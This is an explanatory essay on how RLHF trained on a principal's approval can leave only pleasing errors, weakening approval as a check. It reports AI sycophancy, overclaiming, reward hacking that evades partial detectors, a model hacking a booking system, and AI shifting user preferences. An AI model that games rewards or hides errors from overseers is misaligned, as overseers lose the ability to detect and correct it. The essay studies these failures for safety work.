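# When a principal's approval both trains an AI and checks it for misread goals

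## Three uses of a principal's approval

An AI assistant acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a user, a team or a company. Principals rarely spell out everything they want, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the request, the circumstances and the principal's reactions, and it sometimes gets the goal wrong. Developers and users commonly use the principal's approval (a thumbs-up, a high rating, a piece of work accepted without changes) to improve the assistant. They also use it to find out where the assistant has gone wrong, and these two uses can conflict.

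Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a report "to help us decide" whether to go ahead with a project. The manager praised the project in earlier messages, so the assistant concludes that its job is to argue for it. The report is clear and every sentence is accurate. It describes the expected benefits at length but omits a weak demand forecast that was in the same folder as the sales figures. The manager, who has never seen the forecast, is delighted and gives the report five stars.

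The manager sincerely wanted help deciding and, if someone had mentioned the forecast, would have wanted it in the report. The assistant therefore made a *misinference*, or misread the goal, by drawing a wrong conclusion about what its principal wanted. If the manager had privately wanted to justify a decision already made, the report would have been exactly right and there would have been no misinference. The assistant's error is a *pleasing misinference*, because the principal approves of the result when judging it. If the assistant had instead taken the request to be for a history of the project and delivered forty pages of old minutes, the manager would have sent them back, and the misinference would have been a *displeasing* one. Whether a misinference pleases depends on the judge as well as on the error. The same one-sided report would have annoyed a manager who disliked the project,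 and it would have annoyed this manager too if the forecast had been in view.

The five stars can serve as evidence about what the manager wants. The assistant, or whoever builds it, asks why the manager liked the report and updates its view of what the manager wants. The manager may like short paragraphs, may have wanted the project defended, or may not have known about the forecast. A careful interpreter would give less weight to a rating from someone who could not see what the report left out. OpenAI takes this approach to style in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version treats users' comments and context as evidence of how they like their answers written.

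The stars can also serve as a reward. A training procedure then adjusts the assistant to make outputs like this one more likely, whatever the reason for the rating, and nobody has to form a view about the manager. A *training signal* is anything that makes some of a model's behaviours more likely and others less likely. After enough of these rewards, the assistant writes more one-sided reports for managers who sound keen.

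The stars can also serve as an *error check*, which is anything people use to find out whether the model has made a mistake. The manager's firm is wondering whether to trust the assistant with bigger jobs. It looks through the ratings, which doesn't change the assistant, and concludes from a row of fives that the assistant understands what people ask of it.

Approval has to meet a different standard in each role. It is useful as evidence to the extent that the interpreter knows what led to it. It improves the assistant as a reward if better outputs tend to get higher ratings across all the assistant's work. It works as an error check only if the principal approves less often when the assistant has misread the goal than when it has understood it. Approval that works well as a reward on average can still fail that test on the mistakes the assistant still makes.

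One click of approval often serves several of these purposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation the human prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorizes consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies training data. With AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, the user now has all of these roles. The paper notes that developers commonly train the underlying models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents partly by how frequently users disapprove.

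### From ratings to training

The best-known way to turn approval into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model stands in for people because people could not rate every answer that training requires. Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and, for tasks such as mathematics, with rewards that a program can verify. A program cannot check whether a report helped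 a manager decide, so somebody still has to judge the report's quality.

Optimizing a stand-in for a goal can make it a worse stand-in, a problem the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten this to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call it a *Goodhart effect* when optimization causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen. The term also covers a relationship that weakens without collapsing.

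*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked example in which a model produces output A 49 percent of the time, output B 49 percent and output C 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores under a flawed reward are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks sound at first because it ranks A above B, as true quality does, and the model rarely produces C. Average quality starts at 0.743. Training then multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and a smaller λ means harder optimization, and rescales the results to sum to one. At λ = 0.1, average quality rises to about 0.82. At λ = 0.005, the model produces C about 69 percent of the time and average quality falls to about 0.55. With even harder optimization, the model produces almost nothing but C, which has the lowest quality but the highest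 reward.

### How much a verdict should change one's mind

These invented figures show how much one can learn from a five-star rating. Out of 100 reports, the assistant misreads the goal in 20, so the *base rate* of misreading is 20 percent. The manager approves 90 percent of the reports based on a correct reading and 30 percent of those based on a misreading. The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is its probability if the assistant understood the goal, divided by its probability if the assistant misread it. For approval this is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The manager approves 72 reports based on a correct reading and 6 based on a misreading, so approval lowers the chance of a misreading from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Rejection raises it to about 64 percent, because 14 of the 22 rejected reports are based on misreadings. The likelihood ratio measures a check's *diagnostic value*, meaning how far its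 verdict should change one's belief that an error is present, and a ratio of 1 means the verdict should not change that belief at all.

Now suppose the assistant improves and misreads the goal in only 10 reports out of 100, but these misreadings suit the manager, who approves 9 of the 10. The manager still approves 90 percent of sound reports, so the likelihood ratio has fallen to 0.9/0.9, or 1. Of the 90 approved reports, 9 (10 percent) rest on a misread goal, the same as the base rate. The assistant is better on average, with half as many mistakes as before, but the manager's approval no longer helps anyone find the mistakes that remain.

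*Held-out data* are data that developers keep out of a model's training so that they can test it on material it has not adapted to. Error checks can be held out too. If a colleague of the manager compares every tenth report with the original request and the project files, and nobody uses the colleague's verdicts for training, that comparison is a *held-out check*. Lambert describes an early case from RLHF in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and fitted one reward model for training and another for testing. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test one. Without a separate measure, developers can easily miss this turning point. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that the reward keeps rising and the model stays within its permitted distance from the starting point, so the usual training charts look healthy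 while quality falls.

But splitting the ratings would not have caught the manager's report. Both halves come from the same kind of human judgement, so a mistake that pleases the raters scores well on both. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task, from over-optimization, where the model really improves on a measure that was never quite the right one.

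### Intent alignment and the hope of later correction

This bears on a central aim of AI safety research, which Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, calls *intent alignment*. Interviewed by AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, he defined it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An AI can meet this definition and still make honest mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal prefers oranges. The assistant that wrote the manager's report could also be aligned in this sense, since it tried to help but misjudged what would count as help.

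Christiano accepts such errors because he expects people and their AI systems to correct them. His *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a corrigible AI as one that helps him "correct any mistakes I made", keeps him informed about its behaviour and leaves him in control. Even an AI that only roughly understands its principal's preferences, he argues, can predict that the principal would like it to understand them better and would object to lies, so it will help to improve its understanding. On this view, designers need only land somewhere in what Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction, rather than hit a narrow target. From there the system moves towards acceptable behaviour, and probable errors "will be gracefully corrected".

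AI companies have built a version of this hope into their published guidelines. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that because training is imperfect, humans must be able to "identify and correct" harmful values or mistaken views in the company's models. It also says that helpfulness does not mean pleasing the user. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec. OpenAI's models are meant to understand what people intend and value, beyond the letter of an instruction, while remaining subject to human oversight. The company concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

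Infobae describes two provisions that closely fit the manager's case. A model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. A model should not infer that someone wants a particular perspective merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. An assistant that followed these provisions would not have assumed anything from the manager's warm tone, or would at least have stated the assumption at the top of the report, where the manager could object.

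Without that line at the top, correction depends on someone noticing the error. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argues that a model that does not know it is misaligned will not try to hide its actions, so people will have plenty of opportunities to correct it. An example from the same talk shows how people can miss such an opportunity. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name over someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which would not prompt anyone to look further.

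*Corrigibility* leaves a similar gap. Christiano argues that if people are on average unhappy with how corrigible a well-meaning AI is, the AI must be mistaken about their preferences. But the AI can also be mistaken when people are content, as the manager with the five-star report shows. Christiano's defenders can reply that an AI that really tries to help would interpret the stars as evidence rather than simply collect them as a reward.

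John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is much more pessimistic. Engineers make progress by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and Wentworth argues that RLHF fixes some problems while making the rest far less visible. A critic in the comments objected that he treats correction as something that either works or fails, when a technique that fixes some problems and hides others might still do more good than harm. The objection counts against Wentworth's conclusion that RLHF is a uniquely terrible strategy. But it doesn't refute his point about visibility, because an assistant can improve overall while its remaining errors become harder to see.

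### Rating errors, tampering and deception

The manager's case involves none of the better-known problems it resembles. Raters sometimes press the wrong button or skim, but these random errors affect good and bad reports alike, and collecting more ratings reduces their influence. More ratings would not have helped here, because other managers who liked their projects and had not seen the forecast would have approved for the same reason. Dragan notes more generally that systematically biased feedback leads to wrong conclusions even in a system that carefully tracks its own uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a tired overseer accepts any fluent rationale from an agent. Fatigue would make matters worse, but a rested and attentive manager who lacked the forecast would still have given five stars.

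Tampering with the reward channel means interfering with the rating itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which moves the metric without teaching the students anything. The manager's five-star ratings are genuine, so the misreading would remain even if the firm completely secured its ratings database.

This assistant believes it did what the manager asked, so it is not being deceptive. Deception would require it to know that the manager wanted a balanced report and write a one-sided one anyway for a better rating. Training can also lead to hidden problems without any intent to hide them. Wentworth compares RLHF to a software firm that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on an executive's dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so programs fail silently and the dashboard improves. He adds that selection pressure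 is enough to make organizations hide problems in this way, even when no employee consciously tries to. A reward makes pleasing behaviour more common whether it came from a sincere mistake or from calculation. Sincere mistakes may even be harder to catch by questioning, since an assistant that misread the goal would answer in good faith that it had done what the manager wanted.

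## The argument that approval stops revealing misread goals

The manager's five-star report is one instance of a general argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI sometimes misreads what its principal wants.
2. Approval depends on how a result looks to the principal, so some misreadings please.
3. Training makes approved behaviour more common and disapproved behaviour rarer.
4. The principal relies on the same approval to check for misreadings.
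5. So the misreadings that remain after training are mostly ones that the check passes.

How much weight "mostly" can bear in the conclusion depends on how thoroughly training removes the misreadings that displease.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant takes on 1,000 tasks and reads the goal correctly in 800 of them. Of the 200 misreadings, 150 displease the principal and 50 please. The principal approves 95 percent of the results based on a correct reading, or 760 of the 800. At this stage approval is a fairly good check. It catches 150 of the 200 misreadings (75 percent), and 760 of the 810 approved results (93.8 percent) come from a correct reading. Approval is 3.8 times as likely after a correct reading as after a misreading (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.25).

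Developers now train the assistant on these verdicts. In 100 of the 150 tasks where it had misread the goal in a displeasing way, it learns to read the goal correctly. In the other 50, it replaces the displeasing misreading with a pleasing one, much as if it had stopped sending the manager old minutes and started sending one-sided reports. Accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent and approval from 81 to 95.5 percent.

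Training has made the assistant more accurate, but the principal approves all 100 results that still rest on a misreading. Only 855 of the 955 approved results (89.5 percent) rest on a correct reading, a smaller share than before training. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 0.95. Because this is below 1, approval is now very weak evidence that the assistant misread the goal. The principal still rejects 45 results, but all of them are sound, so checking the rejections would uncover no misread goals.

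Now suppose training had turned all 150 displeasing misreadings into correct readings. The assistant would misread only the 50 goals whose misreadings already pleased the principal. About 94.8 percent of approved results would then rest on a correct reading, but approval would still reveal none of the 50 misreadings.

| | Before training | After training, 50 errors become pleasing | After training, all 150 corrected |
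|---|---|---|---|
| Goals read correctly | 800 | 900 | 950 |
| Displeasing misreadings | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasing misreadings | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of results approved | 81% | 95.5% | 95.25% |
| Approved results that rest on a correct reading | 93.8% | 89.5% | 94.8% |
| Misreadings that approval catches | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Training removes the visible errors. This harms nobody and doesn't change the number of pleasing errors, but it is enough on its own to make the check useless. Training can also add pleasing errors, which lowers the share of approved results that are right.

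The first effect can be seen in the likelihood ratio *a*/*q*, where *a* is the approval rate for correct readings and *q* is the approval rate for misreadings. As training removes displeasing misreadings, *q* rises towards 1, however many pleasing ones there are. With 75 displeasing misreadings left beside the original 50 pleasing ones, the ratio is about 2.4. With 10 left, it is about 1.1, so approval has lost most of its value as a check well before training removes the last displeasing misreading.

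The ratio *a*/*q* doesn't depend on the total number of misreadings. This matters for the most obvious objection to the first premise, that better models will hardly ever misread anyone. A model that misread only 20 goals in 1,000, all of them pleasingly, would deserve a good deal of trust, since about 98 percent of its approved results would be right. But the ratio would still be 0.95, and the principal would need evidence other than approval to learn that the error rate was low.

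### Earlier versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings accurately must therefore learn to predict these errors too, including when people will wrongly give high scores. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly maximized such ratings would kill the raters, which is a far stronger claim than the five-step argument needs.

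His item 27 is closer to the worked example. He writes that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In the example, the first effect corresponds to the 100 tasks that training corrected, and the second to the 50 where a pleasing misreading replaced a displeasing one.

In a 2023 dialogue titled *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asked John Wentworth to explain item 20, which he did not understand. Tyre's first guess at its meaning is very close to the argument here. He said that when a system is trained on people's ratings of its outputs, there is "adverse selection for outputs that look good to the human rater". Trainers penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reinforce the ones they miss. He wondered whether people could avoid this by rating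 descriptions of outcomes in advance, so that they never rated the system's own work. He then realized that somebody would still have to turn those ratings into a reward model, and that the system would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead.

Wentworth agreed that this loop is dangerous but took item 20 to be about something else. He thought human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations, rather than slightly biased, and that training favours the rating over what people want wherever the two differ. Tyre asked whether omniscient raters would solve the problem. Wentworth replied that they roughly would, because their ratings would never differ from what people want during training. An omniscient manager would have known about the missing forecast and sent the report back, so the second premise would not hold for that manager.

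Wentworth's earlier essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, explains why RLHF would hide problems from the people who have to fix them. He argues that people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, so RLHF selects for those kinds, even in systems with little ability. His example is a neural network that learned to hold its hand in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer as if it were grasping the ball. One of the failures he considers most likely is that an organization building advanced AI will notice some problems early, try to train them away, and end up with problems that are harder to notice.

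*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022, collects eight researchers' views on Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agreed with item 20 but hoped to make the oversight smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit the oversight's systematic errors. On item 27, a respondent complained that Yudkowsky writes as if training would definitely produce the deceptive model, when it is unclear whether it would produce that or an aligned one. In the example, the disagreement is about how the 150 visible errors will divide between correct readings and pleasing misreadings.

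### Approval as the goal itself

A critic can reject the second premise. If wanting something is just being disposed to approve of it, then the manager who gave five stars got what they wanted, and a misread request can never win approval. For some requests this is nearly true. Someone who asks for a limerick about their cat and laughs at the result has got what they wanted. On such tasks approval would be an excellent check for misread goals.

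But the manager had a purpose that a report could fail to serve, and by the manager's own standards, the report should have included the forecast. The critic might answer that the goal is whatever the principal would approve of if they knew all the relevant facts, but this concedes that the approval principals actually give can differ from the goal. Developers train on that actual approval, and principals also use it to check for misread goals.

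People's approval is also less firmly tied to a settled preference than one might expect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91 percent of these 200 swaps and often defended the wrong response. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". If approval constituted the goal, swapping the answers changed this person's goal.

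The participants were unfamiliar with the texts and had no stake in them. Earlier studies that Wu cites found that people were more likely to notice when researchers reversed their moral or political views. Similarly, the manager would presumably notice a report that argued against the project. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about paid raters, whose choices train reward models, than about principals judging their own affairs.

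An AI can also influence what its principal approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them in ways the person may not want. If the manager's approval defined the goal, an assistant that had misread the manager could correct its mistake by changing the manager's mind.

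A milder objection is that people's goals are vague, so any reading they accept is as good as another. In his dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth replied with a story about Alice, who wants a "flurgle" but isn't sure whether that means a chair, a petunia or a volcano. A petunia may or may not be what she wants, and her uncertainty doesn't make it the right thing to give her. Tyre countered that training conveys far more information than one strange word and is more like a million rounds of twenty questions. But even a million rounds would establish only what Alice approves of, unless her answers also reflected what she wants.

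The second premise also requires that results can look better than they are, as they often do in current systems. *K-Bench* (2026) measured how AI agents handled real scientific requests. Depending on the model, between 6.4 and 68.2 percent of assessments were tagged for overclaiming. More capable models did not reliably have lower rates, and two models with almost the same overall score had rates of 9.7 and 32.6 percent. An agent can overclaim without having misread the goal, but a principal who believes the claims will approve of work that falls short.

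### Corrections that carry over to unseen errors

The third premise assumes that training can remove one kind of misreading without affecting similar ones, but models generalize. When the manager sends back forty pages of minutes, the assistant might learn to think about what a report is for, which would lead it to include the forecast too. Training on the errors people see would then also remove some of the errors they don't see.

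Some evidence supports this. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives, so honesty about checkable facts carried over to things people could not check. But unlike those models, an assistant that sincerely misread the manager has nothing to admit.

Other results are less encouraging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining a reward model on faults discovered during training did not stop the language model from exploiting it. Two experiments with the same arithmetic game suggest that the result depends heavily on how many forms of cheating the check covers. In this game, a model can cheat by altering the code that states the problem or tests the answer. In *Countdown-Code* (2026),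 the detector caught every form of cheating, and penalties suppressed it while the model's real performance kept improving. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues used a detector that caught only one form. Penalties eliminated that form, but another rose from 1.6 percent of attempts to about 26 percent, so anyone relying on the detector could have concluded that the model was not cheating. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which this would happen and did not measure how common it is in practice.

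A difficulty Tyre raised helps explain why generalization could go either way. A model that has learned not to stab, shoot or freeze people needs to generalize to respecting their bodily autonomy, or it will find a way to harm them that nobody listed. If it generalizes further, to doing whatever earns a good rating, people lose that protection. Approval gives the model no reason to stop at the right point. The manager's rejection of the minutes fits both "serve the manager's purpose" and "please the manager", while the five stars for the one-sided report fit only "please the manager".

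Even when generalization goes well, it improves the assistant more than the check. Suppose training corrects all 150 displeasing misreadings and half of the 50 pleasing ones. About 97 percent of approved results then come from a correct reading, but approval catches none of the 25 remaining misreadings. The objection gives good reason to expect fewer hidden errors, but approval would still work as a check only if a fair number of the remaining errors were visible.

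A separate doubt about the third premise is whether training on approval adds many pleasing errors. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe, at each stage of training in three openly documented models. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

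If sycophancy is a good guide, the worked example's figure of 50 new pleasing errors seems too pessimistic for these models. But all three were trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers, not with RLHF, which repeatedly generates and scores new answers and might have a larger effect. The findings also don't count against the other effect, because training on approval can still remove displeasing errors from a model that already tended to please.

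### Second thoughts after the consequences

Principals keep learning after they give approval. Suppose the manager goes ahead with the project, demand disappoints, and somebody finds the forecast in the folder. The manager who gave five stars now complains, which reveals a misreading that had initially pleased them. The fourth premise is then false of this manager, who can check the work a second time with more information.

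People who withdraw their approval after acting on an assistant's advice expose some misreadings in this way, but consequences can take a long time to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that only a large-scale test lasting decades could have revealed. Consequences can also be hard to trace to their cause. If the project fails, the manager may blame the market, and if it succeeds despite the weak forecast, nobody has a reason to open the folder.

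A rating given a month later would have its own faults, because hindsight is not always more accurate. Wentworth points out in the dialogue that people's reports of how happy they are during an activity poorly match both what they predict beforehand and what they remember afterwards. He says that queues take up 95 percent of his time during a day at a theme park but about 30 percent of his memory of it.

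If later verdicts are more informative, developers will also want to train on them. The assistant would then learn to write reports that managers still like a month later. That would correct more misreadings than training on first impressions, but it would leave the ones that managers still haven't noticed after a month.

### Fewer errors or a working check

A principal could accept the whole argument and still prefer the trained assistant, which misreads 100 goals instead of 200. A 2026 essay, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, makes a good case for this kind of trade. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) Its author accepts that training on a stand-in for good behaviour leaves behind the failures that the stand-in misses, and considers this very dangerous. But the author also thinks such training has made today's models helpful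 and honest in most situations. The essay quotes Neel Nanda's observation that everything developers do in training puts pressure on some stand-in for what they want. On that view, developers could hardly train at all if they refused to use imperfect signals.

The critic who thought that RLHF might do more good than harm made a similar point. Wentworth replied that companies will in any case fix the problems their customers notice, so safety researchers add little by working on methods for fixing them. That may be sound advice about how researchers should spend their time, but it gives the manager's firm no reason to turn down an assistant that makes half as many mistakes.

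Whether training helps the firm depends on what it does with results it dislikes. If it uses everything the assistant produces without looking, training is plainly an improvement, because it cuts misreadings from 200 to 100. If it sends rejected work back until the assistant gets it right, training reduces the results it sends back from 190 to 45 but doubles the pleasing misreadings that get through unnoticed, from 50 to 100. Had training corrected all 150 visible errors instead, the firm would have less work to send back, and the number of misreadings getting through would stay at 50.

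The firm therefore wants to know whether its assistant misreads 100 goals or 50, but it cannot learn this from the principal's approval. The principal approves 95.5 percent of the results from the assistant that misreads 100 goals and 95.25 percent of those from the assistant that misreads 50, so a firm that chose by approval rate would pick the assistant that misreads twice as many goals.

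## When optimization makes pleasing mistakes more common

The firm could end up with 100 pleasing misreadings or 50, depending on how training treats them compared with the other answers the assistant might have given. A model can usually answer the same request in several ways. Asked for a report "to help us decide", it might write a balanced report on most attempts and a one-sided one on the rest. Training changes how likely each answer is, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for the direction and size of that change.

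### The covariance formula

The formula describes an idealized version of RLHF, which raises the reward while penalizing departures from the untrained model (the model before RLHF). Training reweights the answers by the same rule as in the earlier example with outputs A, B and C. The weight on an answer with reward r is now written exp(βr), where the optimization strength β replaces 1/λ.

Let g record whether an answer shows some behaviour, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Theorem 1 of the paper then gives the change in how often the behaviour occurs on a given prompt:

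share after training − share before training = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the untrained model's answers to that prompt, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the same answers. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average exp(βr) than answers that don't. The paper applies this to agreement with a user's false belief, but g can stand for any behaviour, including a pleasing misreading.

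With only two groups of answers, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose a share p of the untrained model's answers are pleasing misreadings. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) among them and m₀ the average among all other answers. The share of pleasing misreadings then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

If a model produces pleasing misreadings 20 percent of the time, those misreadings get a reward of 1, all other answers get 0, and β is 1, then m₁ is e, or about 2.72, and m₀ is 1. Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8, or about 1.34. The share of pleasing misreadings rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72/1.34, or about 20 percentage points, to about 40 percent of answers. The share is 65 percent at β = 2 and 97 percent at β = 5.

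This case assumes that the principal likes the misreading better than a correct answer. Pleasing misreadings can crowd out correct answers only if they earn more reward. If the principal likes both equally, training does much less damage. Suppose that on every request the model reads the goal correctly 80 percent of the time, misreads it pleasingly 5 percent and misreads it displeasingly 15 percent, the same proportions as in the 1,000-task example. Correct answers and pleasing misreadings both earn 1, and displeasing misreadings earn 0. However hard developers optimize, the model will still give 16 correct answers for each pleasing misreading, so pleasing misreadings can't exceed about 5.9 percent of its answers.

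The change also depends on the factor p(1 − p), so it is close to zero if the untrained model almost never misreads a request. With p at 0.1 percent and the other figures as in the first case, the share rises only to 0.27 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that stays confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is largely unaffected. But this protection weakens as optimization gets stronger. Unless the model never produces the pleasing misreading, its odds still grow by a factor of m₁/m₀, however rare it was to begin with. At β = 10, the same 0.1 percent would become about 96 percent.

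At the other extreme, if the model always misreads a request in the same pleasing way, p is 1 and training leaves the error in place. Training makes a pleasing error more common on requests that the model sometimes gets right, if the error earns more approval than the alternatives.

### Weak and strong optimization

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. Pleasing misreadings then become more common if their average reward is higher than that of the other answers. In the first worked case, setting β to 0.1 raises their share from 20 to about 21.6 percent.

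Average rewards are a poor guide to the effect of strong optimization, because exp(βr) gives enormous weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where the effect reverses direction as optimization gets stronger. Suppose pleasing misreadings always earn 1, while a tenth of the other answers are outstanding and earn 3 and the rest earn 0. The misreadings have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 their share rises from 20 to 23 percent. At β = 2, the outstanding answers dominate and the share of misreadings falls to about 4 percent. Strong optimization can also make misreadings more common despite a lower average reward, if a few of them please the principal more than any correct answer could.

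Developers can also apply a reward without further training, by having the model write N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. In this *best-of-N* method, the behaviour's share changes by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the proportion of the untrained model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny advantage in reward has the same effect as a huge one. If a fifth of answers are pleasing misreadings and these always outrank the rest, the method selects a misreading whenever at least one of the N answers is one, which happens 59 percent of the time with 4 answers and 97 percent with 16.

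### How raters' bias gets into the reward

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn raters' comparisons into rewards. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another is an S-shaped logistic function of the difference between the answers' rewards. If the pleasing misreading's reward is higher by 1, as in the worked case, raters choose it over another answer about 73 percent of the time.

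Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias using only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. They convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds and average over these pairs. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers if and only if this bias is positive. When the fit is only approximate, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the model's error.

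Winning a majority of votes doesn't guarantee agreement a higher average reward. Suppose raters prefer 90 percent of the agreeing answers with probability 0.7, but choose the other 10 percent, which are absurd, only one time in 10,000. Agreement wins 63 percent of comparisons, yet its average reward is lower than the alternative's, because the reward model has to score the absurd answers very low to fit their losing almost every time.

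Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this. If they are right, principals are an especially poor source of reward when they rate work done on their own instructions, as the manager who believed in the project did with the report.

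Other biases have nothing to do with agreement. A study with human raters in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do significantly affect which of its behaviours they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may bias many raters in the same direction. Developers who check quality by looking for disagreement between raters would then miss the bias. A trait can spread even when raters don't care for it, if it tends to appear in high-quality outputs. In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the share of a model's outputs with such a trait rose from about 19 percent to 100 percent.

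### Which answers reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all 128 with three publicly available reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

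On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers, sycophancy increased with N on these prompts and decreased on the others, as the scores predicted. That model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

On the remaining 60 to 70 percent of prompts, the reward pushed towards correcting the user. This may help explain why Yang, Zehr and colleagues earlier found that preference training raised sycophancy in only some of their comparisons. The percentages also depend on how the researchers obtained the answers. They told the generating model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging tone. The reward models were also fairly small public ones, whereas companies often use larger private ones.

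### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. The penalty is ln(m₁/m₀)/β if m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. In the worked case the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of the pleasing misreadings and keeps their share at 20 percent. Among trained models that are no more sycophantic than the untrained one, the corrected model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

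It does not change the original 20 percent, and the researchers did not test it. They point out that a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so they propose a single penalty that works on average. They also cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

The correction requires a person or program that can label the error. For sycophancy, this means recognizing both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with the user. According to the paper, an answer can agree by framing a topic selectively, which is hard to tell apart from neutrality, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes. The manager's report is similarly hard to label, because nobody could have labelled it as a misreading without knowing about the missing forecast. Anyone who could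 reliably apply that label would already have a better error check than the manager's approval.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The covariance formula covers only some of the ways optimization can make approval an unreliable measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects, and only adversarial effects require an AI that acts strategically.

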